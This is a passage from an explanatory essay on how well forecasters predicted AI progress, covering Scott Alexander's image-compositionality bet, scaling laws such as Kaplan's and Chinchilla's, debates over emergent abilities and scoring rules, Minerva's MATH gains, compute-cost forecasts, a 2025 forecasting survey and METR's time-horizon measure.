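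Human judgements also suggest that DALL-E 2 was a smaller step than it seemed. When Ramesh and colleagues asked people to compare its pictures with GLIDE's, they chose DALL-E 2's as more realistic 49% of the time and as the better match for the caption 45% of the time. DALL-E 2 clearly won only on variety, with 71%. Much of what amazed people in April 2022 had therefore been possible with GLIDE four months earlier. Similarly, many people who tried ChatGPT later that year saw two years of progress at once.

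Imagen, announced in May, was more of an advance. When people were asked whether one of its pictures or a real photograph looked more real, they chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, and about 44% when there were no people in the scene. If nobody could tell the difference, the figure would be 50%.

Forecasters of image quality also had less evidence to work with than forecasters of language models. For language models, researchers had fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, responding to DALL-E 2's faults in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, knew of only one such law for diffusion models, which was old and probably came from badly tuned experiments.

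### Alexander's bet

DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, the ability to put the right attributes on the right objects in the right relations. Ramesh and colleagues admitted that it was worse than GLIDE at drawing a red cube on top of a blue one. They suspected that CLIP's summary of a picture doesn't record which colour belongs to which object. Gwern agreed, and argued in 2022 that the faults came from DALL-E 2's particular design and its tiny text encoder. Gwern thought existing language models were good enough to fix them without any new kind of system, but gave no date or probability for this.

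Scott Alexander, who later graded the AI Impacts surveys, expected such problems to disappear "with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor thought this naive. In Vitor's view, the program needed an internal model of the world, and solving the problem properly would be about as hard as building human-level AI. In June 2022 they agreed to bet on five scenes:

- Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth.
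- Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
- Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
- 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands.

On 1 June 2025, the best available image model, chosen by Alexander, would draw each scene ten times. He would win if at least three of the five scenes had at least one picture that was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute. The loser would pay $100, according to the terms quoted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Surge AI, a company that later judged some of the pictures, gave the stake as $3,000, but Alexander's post ends by asking Vitor for $100, so $100 is almost certainly right.

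The terms were strict about details but generous about failures. Suppose a model gets a scene right one time in 15. Its chance of at least one correct picture in ten is

1 − (14/15)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.50

If that is true of all five scenes, the model also has an even chance of getting three or more right, which would win the bet, even though 14 out of 15 of its pictures are wrong.

| Date of test | Model | Scenes passed | Who judged |
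|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| September 2022 | Parti | 2 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 0 | Alexander |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

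Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Imagen had managed the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google didn't allow Imagen to draw people, so he had replaced the humans with robots. He pointed out that Google had announced Imagen in May, so a winning model had probably existed before he made the bet.

Alexander's readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, which hires people to label data and evaluate AI models, had ten of his staff judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat. Only five accepted the best llama, because the others weren't sure that the globe on its rear was a bell or that it was attached. None accepted the farmer, who looked like an ordinary robot with an orange basketball. Chen also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, which is a good check because someone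 who knows what a picture is meant to show can easily be too generous. Alexander, for example, had counted the robot as a farmer partly because it wore a little hat. The published guesses for the farmer scene mention neither a farmer nor a cathedral.

Alexander agreed to wait. When Surge AI tried again with newer models in January 2024, DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine of ten pictures and the farmer in two. It never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth, though it came close with the astronaut and the fox. Midjourney, a popular commercial image generator, got all 50 of its pictures wrong.

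On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, much more than the bet required. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, counting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Gwern wasn't entirely neutral, having argued three years earlier that known techniques would solve such problems. But the result doesn't depend on the judge, since even one of Alexander's sharpest critics accepted it.

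The bet shows that Vitor was too pessimistic. If both sides bet honestly at even odds, Vitor thought Alexander had less than a 50% chance of winning, so Alexander's win carried more than one bit of surprise for Vitor. But Alexander's original expectation of "a few months" was too optimistic, because DALL-E 3 still failed 19 months after the bet.

### The crowd expected faster progress

Forecasters on Metaculus were too optimistic as well. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) opened in December 2022 and asked whether a model would satisfy Edwin Chen by the end of 2023. The site shows a combined forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters, but doesn't date it. The question resolved No, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.81 and 3.3 bits of surprise.

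Alexander says that users of prediction markets had put the chance lower, at 62%. He may have been quoting a figure from a different site or an earlier date. At 62%, the Brier score would be 0.38 and the surprise 1.4 bits. On either figure, the crowd expected a win that didn't happen, whereas the crowds forecasting MATH and MMLU results in 2021 predicted scores that were too low.

The result was also close. DALL-E 3 passed two scenes and nearly passed a third, so a slightly more lenient judge could have answered Yes. The forecasters knew that Chen would decide, and he had already rejected Alexander's claim once, so they may have misjudged his standards more than the technology. We can't tell from a single question. But this example does show that people who follow AI closely don't always underestimate the speed of progress.

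### Is compositionality solved?

One critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet. But he objected to the opening of Alexander's post, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Getting five particular scenes right doesn't show that a model can combine any objects in any way.

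Marcus supported this with new prompts. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. He found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

These are familiar weaknesses. In 2022 Yu and colleagues found that Parti could usually draw up to seven objects of one kind, but almost always failed when a prompt gave numbers for several kinds. It placed things on the left or right more or less at random. When they asked for a plate with no bananas, it drew bananas. It also had trouble with unusual arrangements, such as a horse riding an astronaut. Marcus's prompt combines counting, missing parts and unusual bodies, so it is much harder than a prompt for a cat in a top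 hat.

He also suspected that developers may have trained their models on the five prompts, which had long been public. That is possible, and developers do read their critics. Google's DrawBench included a category of prompts that Marcus, Ernest Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had used to test DALL-E 2 about a month earlier. But DALL-E 3 still failed three of Alexander's scenes after they had been public for a year and a half. GPT-4o also succeeded on a similar new prompt from Marcus, which asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Memorising the five scenes wouldn't have helped with that, so the improvement seems real, if limited.

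Alexander had anticipated part of the objection. His post includes a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong, for a picture of a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven with a key sits on its shoulder. He compares the model to a person who hears a long description once and then draws it from memory. On this view, the number of details models can handle will keep growing, especially once they can draw a picture in stages and check it against the prompt. Marcus thinks the failures come from limitations built into this kind of model. Either explanation could account for failures on long prompts, so we can't tell from either writer's examples which one is right.

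Newer models have fixed some of the old faults. In a 2026 update, Gwern wrote that several generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, could put large amounts of accurate text in a picture. This confirms Gwern's 2022 prediction about spelling, but a model that spells perfectly can still make other errors, such as drawing a bear with the wrong number of heads.

Marcus predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered Alexander another bet. Before betting, they would have to agree on how many failures count as "easy to find" and how long Marcus may spend looking.

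## Could the gains have been predicted from trends in scale?

The forecasters in the contests and surveys relied mostly on judgement. By 2020 they could have used a more mechanical method, because researchers had measured how language models improve as they grow, and anyone could extend the curves to larger models. The curves have held up well over an enormous range. But they predict how well a model guesses text, not how well it writes programs or solves mathematics problems, which is what surprised people.

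### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers measure a language model's error by the loss, which is the average over many tokens (words or pieces of words) of

−ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

This loss is the logarithmic score from the discussion of human forecasters, with natural logarithms instead of base 2. It therefore measures how surprising real text is, on average, given the model's predictions. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5% (*e*<sup>−2</sup>).

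Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When there was plenty of training text, the loss closely followed a simple formula:

*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and for computing power, with ten times the computing power lowering the loss by about 11%. Within reasonable limits, the shape of the network hardly mattered.

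In 2022 the Chinchilla team put size and text into one formula. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives it as

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The team chose the five constants to fit more than 400 training runs.

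The two laws led to different recommendations for using ten times the computing power. Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text, while the Chinchilla team recommended increasing both by a little over three times. Most developers had been building larger and larger models while keeping the text at about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's advantage over those models came from correcting the balance between model size and text, so a forecaster who trusted the 2020 recommendation had no reason to expect it.

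The Chinchilla team's own numbers also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original software had stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the third term by about 13% for a typical amount of text. Taken literally, the original fit recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, though the team had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected formula agrees with 20:

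*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>

We can use it to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, the larger DeepMind model that it outscored.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Loss by the formula | 2.000 | 1.974 |
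| MMLU score | 60% | 67.5% |

DeepMind used about the same computing power to train Gopher and Chinchilla. According to the scaling law, Chinchilla's loss is only about 1% lower, and the typical probability of the correct next token rises from 13.5% to 13.9%. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU. To predict that gain, a forecaster would have needed to know how MMLU scores vary with loss, which the scaling law does not cover.

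According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the Chinchilla team's original data well, but its predictions also get worse as the gap in computing power between the small models and the large one grows.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Even so, a company that controls its own experiments can extrapolate a long way. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers describe training small models by the same method as GPT-4, with at most 1/10,000 of its computing power. They fitted the curve

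*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

where *C* is computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to predict its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's programming skill, as measured by HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model writes short Python functions. In models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computing power, the average of −log(pass rate) fell smoothly as computing power increased, and OpenAI extended that curve to GPT-4. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

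This shows that some useful skills were predictable under favourable conditions. The method takes the logarithm of the pass rate, which must therefore be above zero, so OpenAI used only problems that small models could sometimes solve. The method couldn't have predicted success on a problem that every small model always failed.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training but published them only with the results. It has also kept secret the model's size and the computing power used to train it. An outside forecaster in 2022 didn't have OpenAI's small models to extrapolate from and didn't know how much computing power GPT-4 would use.

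GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 around the top 10%. Exam results like these drew much attention, but OpenAI's account of its predictions covers code, not exams. OpenAI also concedes that some abilities remain hard to predict. One example is a task called Hindsight Neglect, about whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

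### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

A year earlier, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) that this mixture was typical. They accepted that loss falls predictably with scale and that larger models do better on average over many tasks, but held that nobody could say in advance which particular abilities a new model would have.

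The researchers' clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Addition makes up a tiny part of all text, so a model can get much better at it while its overall loss barely changes. The researchers compare predicting a particular skill to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season.

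They also pointed out that developers may not know what a finished model can do. People can ask a language model about anything, and an ability may go unnoticed until somebody tries it. This makes it hard to forecast even the abilities of a model that already exists.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay at the level of guessing up to some model size and then climb. The paper collects dozens of cases, including the MMLU benchmark. Versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, while versions with 70 billion or more did much better.

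The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a flat graph of scores against model size can mislead. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, which reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM later did much better with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters. An expert looking at the flat line in 2020 could easily have concluded that making models larger would never work on this task.

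By definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extending smaller models' scores on the same test, because those scores are flat and extending them would show no improvement. But something else about the smaller models might have made the ability predictable.

### Ten steps, all or nothing

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a problem takes *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and it earns a mark only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, then

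chance of a correct answer = *p*<sup>*L*</sup>

For a problem with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a task that requires ten correct steps, a large improvement in accuracy per step, from 50% to 70%, raises a model's score by only 3 points. A smaller improvement, from 80% to 95%, raises it by 49 points. Someone who sees only the final scores will think that nothing happened for years and that the model then suddenly learned to do the task.

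Small tests make this worse. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each problem, it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems. Researchers might then conclude that it lacks the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. Performance on four-digit addition seemed to improve abruptly in the larger models when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but it improved gradually when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They also wrote many more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than guessing.

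They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples of emergence. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice, which give no partial credit. This is weaker evidence if most of the tests used those rules anyway. As a more direct check, they rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tests using the Brier score, which reflects the probability a model gives each option. The sudden gains disappeared.

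### What marking leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved among small models while their marks stayed near chance. But they thought that all-or-nothing marking was at best part of the explanation, since abilities also seem to emerge on tasks where the model only has to choose a category. They also couldn't tell from the smoothly improving loss at what size the marks would begin to rise.

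Partial credit can also be too generous, because a sum with only one wrong digit can be off by thousands. If someone needs the right total, a score that counts only exact answers is more useful than partial credit, although that score rises abruptly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether all-or-nothing marking explains why some gains look sudden. They trained more than 30 models and compared each model's loss with its scores on 12 benchmarks. On eight of them, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which included MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option, which is a continuous measure, also stayed flat until that point on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam.

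The Brier score did improve earlier, but a model can improve its score just by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. The version that Du and colleagues used adds up the squared errors for all the options, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts 100% on one at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores may have come from reduced overconfidence.

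Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities that models give to wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% answers correctly if the others get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them gets 40%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the right one.

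Chance in training also affects what a model can do. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. When tested on adding longer numbers, they fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. For such a skill, forecasters could use size to predict only the chance that a model will end up in the better cluster.

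*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. According to the review, it is still unsettled which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model.

A small error in forecasting per-step accuracy becomes a large error in forecasting the score on problems with many steps. Someone who expects 90% accuracy per step and gets 95% is wrong by 5 points per step, but by 25 points on the ten-step score. If they think per-step accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, they should allow for final scores from 20% to 60%. Wide forecasts would therefore have been sensible for a test like MATH, even for someone who was sure progress would be smooth.

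### How MATH scores rose

Scores on MATH were hard to extrapolate because the best score in 2021 was 6.9% and only the final answer counted. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that making models bigger would not be enough.

As a rough illustration, suppose every MATH problem takes ten independent steps. A score of 6.9% then corresponds to about 77% accuracy per step, and Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022 corresponds to 93%. The marking made the improvement look more sudden than it was, but it doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the error rate per step still had to fall from 23% to 7% in little more than a year.

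Minerva combined four things:

- *A larger model.* Google built it on PaLM, whose largest version has about three times as many parameters as GPT-3.
- *Mathematical text.* The developers trained it further on about 26 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics.
- *Step-by-step answers.* The model wrote out its working before giving an answer. This lets it use each intermediate result in the next step, instead of having to produce the answer at once.
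- *Majority voting.* The model attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer.

Voting works because wrong answers are usually spread across many possibilities. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 35% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. A vote among 100 attempts would almost always pick the right answer. If one wrong answer came up in 40% of attempts, voting would lower the chance of getting the right one. Voting also takes extra computing power every time the model answers a question, which a scaling law for training doesn't include.

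Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that MATH scores would not rise through size alone. But the other changes that raised scores were fairly simple, and some worked only because models had grown. Wei and colleagues reported that asking for step-by-step answers did not beat asking for the answer directly until models had about 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who tried it on a small model would have had good reason to give up on it.

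The Hypermind forecasters would have had trouble foreseeing this in August 2021, because the papers that Wei and colleagues cite for step-by-step prompting and for voting date from 2022. The forecasters could still have allowed for new methods in general. Many had appeared in the previous few years, and a forecast based only on size in effect assumes that researchers will stop finding them.

### Steinhardt's list of causes

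Minerva's methods were public by July 2022, which let Jacob Steinhardt list the likely causes of further improvement alongside his forecast for June 2023. He later compared his list with the method OpenAI's researchers used to reach 69.6% with GPT-4.

| Possible cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| A larger, better-trained model | It happened, with GPT-4. His earlier reasoning implied a gain of about 6 points. |
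| Extra training on more mathematical text | The researchers used less, about 1.5 billion tokens against Minerva's 26 billion. |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | It happened, and he credited it with about 8 points. |
| A better way than voting to choose an answer | It worked and added about 10 points, but broke the contest's rules on training data. |

He was right that step-by-step reasoning would improve, but he probably expected the improvement to come from better ways to prompt a finished model. The researchers instead had the model write solutions, kept those with correct answers and trained it on them. They meant this only to teach the model to put each step on its own line. Steinhardt suspected that the training also made it better at mathematics, because a similar technique had raised scores on an easier set of problems from 74% to 82%.

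The amount of mathematical text surprised him for a different reason. He hadn't considered that the next record might come from a system that was worse than Minerva in some way. Different teams build these systems, and a team with a much better base model may not bother to copy everything from the last one. A forecaster who adds up a list of improvements overlooks this by assuming that each new system keeps all the advantages of the one before.

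His reasoning held up better on MMLU. He had predicted that most of the gain would come from general improvements in language models, and GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test. He had slightly underestimated how much scale would help.

Scaling laws implied that a larger model would be better, but Steinhardt still had to guess that a company would release one within the year and that somebody would then train it on mathematics. Even in hindsight, he didn't think it was obvious that both would happen.

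### The missing forecast of money

To turn a scaling law into a forecast for a particular year, we need to know how much computing power developers will buy by then. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both the superforecasters and the experts expected these purchases to grow very little. According to Planned Obsolescence, they put the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030 at around $100–180 million.

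Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. GPT-4, released five months after the tournament, had therefore reached the lower end of the forecast for 2030. Ajeya Cotra's guess, by contrast, was over $1 billion by 2025.

Simple extrapolation would have given a much higher figure than the tournament's $180 million. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 estimate that the computing power used in large training runs doubled about every nine months. Over the eight years to 2030, that trend would multiply computing power by about 1,600. Even if computing became ten times cheaper, the cost of the largest run would rise about 160-fold. It would reach only $180 million if the largest run of 2022 had cost just over $1 million.

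It was already more expensive than that. Wei and colleagues put PaLM's training at about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a chip does 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $1 an hour, PaLM would need about 7 million chip-hours, or $7 million. The same trend would then bring the largest run to about $1.1 billion by 2030. Even if the assumed price were wrong by a factor of two or three, the estimate would still be above the tournament's range.

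The scaling laws made companies more likely to keep increasing their spending. Ganguli and colleagues argued in February 2022 that the laws make large models a safer investment, because developers can calculate roughly how much a model's loss will fall for a given amount of money. Nobody could say exactly which abilities would result, however, and a forecaster could reasonably have doubted that the trend would last, since no company can increase its spending forever.

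A reader of Cotra's essay found in the tournament's report that the experts had at first given much higher figures than the superforecasters. Discussion led the experts to lower their figures a lot, which made their forecasts worse, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. Another reader suspected groupthink, which is possible, but the experts may also have deferred to people with better general forecasting records.

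### Tests of extrapolation in 2025

Researchers have since looked for measures that are easier to extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) builds on OpenAI's work with HumanEval and gives the model *k* attempts at each problem. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

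1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. By allowing more attempts (a larger *k*), researchers can detect improvement in small models that would score almost zero with one attempt. In the study, the choice of *k* affected how predictable the scores were. A larger *k* helps a developer follow a skill from an early stage, but a user who wants one reliable answer still cares about *p*, the chance of success on a single attempt.

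Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods that outsiders can use to forecast the scores of frontier models, meaning those that set a new record for their release date or computing power. Two methods fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores directly to computing power or release date. The other four used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step. This was either a model's Elo rating, which comes from people comparing two models' answers and choosing the better one, or a score that summarises the model's results on several benchmarks.

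To compare the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier models and used it to predict the later models' scores on six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through the common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

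Release date gave the two best results. It may work well because it reflects both increased spending and better methods, while computing power reflects only spending. But a forecaster who uses release date has to assume that both trends will continue at their usual rate. The rankings are also uncertain, since few of the 38 models were on the frontier.

The S-shaped curve helps when scores approach 100%, where a straight line would soon pass the maximum. It helps much less when all the scores are near zero, as the MATH scores were in 2021, because gentle and steep curves look almost the same there. MMLU scores had already risen well above chance, which may be one reason the forecasters' errors were smaller on MMLU.

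Pimpale and colleagues based their main forecast on release date and Elo, partly because companies now rarely disclose computing power. They predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming problems, by January 2026, though they give 85% elsewhere in the paper. The best result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about 6 points below the 87% forecast. That gap is smaller than the method's typical error in the earlier tests. They had warned that the forecast might be too low, because it didn't allow for models that use more computing power on each answer.

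They also predicted that a model with only a few basic tools would score 54%. The two forecasts differ because scores depend heavily on the software around a model, which determines what tools it has and how often it can try again. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple setup and 62.2% with another team's software. That 29-point gain didn't come from training, so a scaling law couldn't have predicted it.

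## Do forecasts of AI progress always turn out too slow?

Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. Pimpale and colleagues' main forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high, and the Metaculus crowd was too early in expecting an image model to meet the conditions of Alexander's bet by the end of 2023. But the most famous misses, on MATH and MMLU, were underestimates. Either forecasts of AI progress tend to be too low, or people mostly remember the ones that were.

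Many people remember the overly optimistic forecasts for self-driving cars. According to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), early forecasters expected mass adoption in the 2020s. The Forum now expects driver assistance, rather than full autonomy, to dominate new private cars through 2035 and beyond. Adoption also depends on regulators and on how the cars cope with ordinary traffic, so the early forecasters may have misjudged these as well as the software.

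Some well-known people have made similar mistakes with dates attached. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the loudest public predictions about AI. By mid-August 2026 the site had ruled on five, and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton: AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
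- Elon Musk: AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman: AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fifth, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, came true. Hinton's claim is the most interesting because people usually cite him as an expert who expected too little progress. He seems to have expected too little on some questions and too much on others.

A list like this can't show that forecasters are generally too optimistic, though. All five claims were that AI would do something by a certain date. Such a claim counts as correct even if AI does it years early, so it can only be wrong by being too optimistic.

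### Forecasts for 2025

A fairer test is to ask for numbers, which can turn out too high or too low, and to publish every result. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, did this when it surveyed 421 people about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers. The last column gives the share of respondents whose 80% range contained the outcome.

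| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
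| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The respondents were not typical. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% said they had some experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, while the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

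These were people who expected fast progress, and on benchmarks they were about right. Two of their five medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Over a third of them also gave ranges that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges did, which is very good calibration. (Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, so that row's last figure may be slightly off.)

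The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before then were well below the final result and later ones were a little above it, so the errors roughly cancelled out. Epoch AI's own analyst had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, so a well-informed person could overestimate progress too.

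On Cybench, some respondents expected the problems to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these might suggest that their models were good at real cyberattacks. This second mistake was more about companies' behaviour than about their models.

The revenue forecast had the largest error. Respondents forecast annualised revenue, which is current income scaled up to a full year. They were given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a single year.

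Although respondents underestimated how much people would pay for AI, they overestimated how much people would worry about it. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem to rise to 2%, about three times the actual figure.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But if the three outcomes were independent and the probabilities were right, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate progress.

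Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores for the next year than other respondents did, but their forecasts were about as accurate.

### The time horizon

Several newer forecasts use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tested models on the same tasks. METR then fits a curve of roughly this form:

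chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter, at *h* / 4<sup>1/*β*</sup>. If *β* is 0.86, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two. The hours are a person's, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

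Horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters usually quote a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/*d*</sup> in a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
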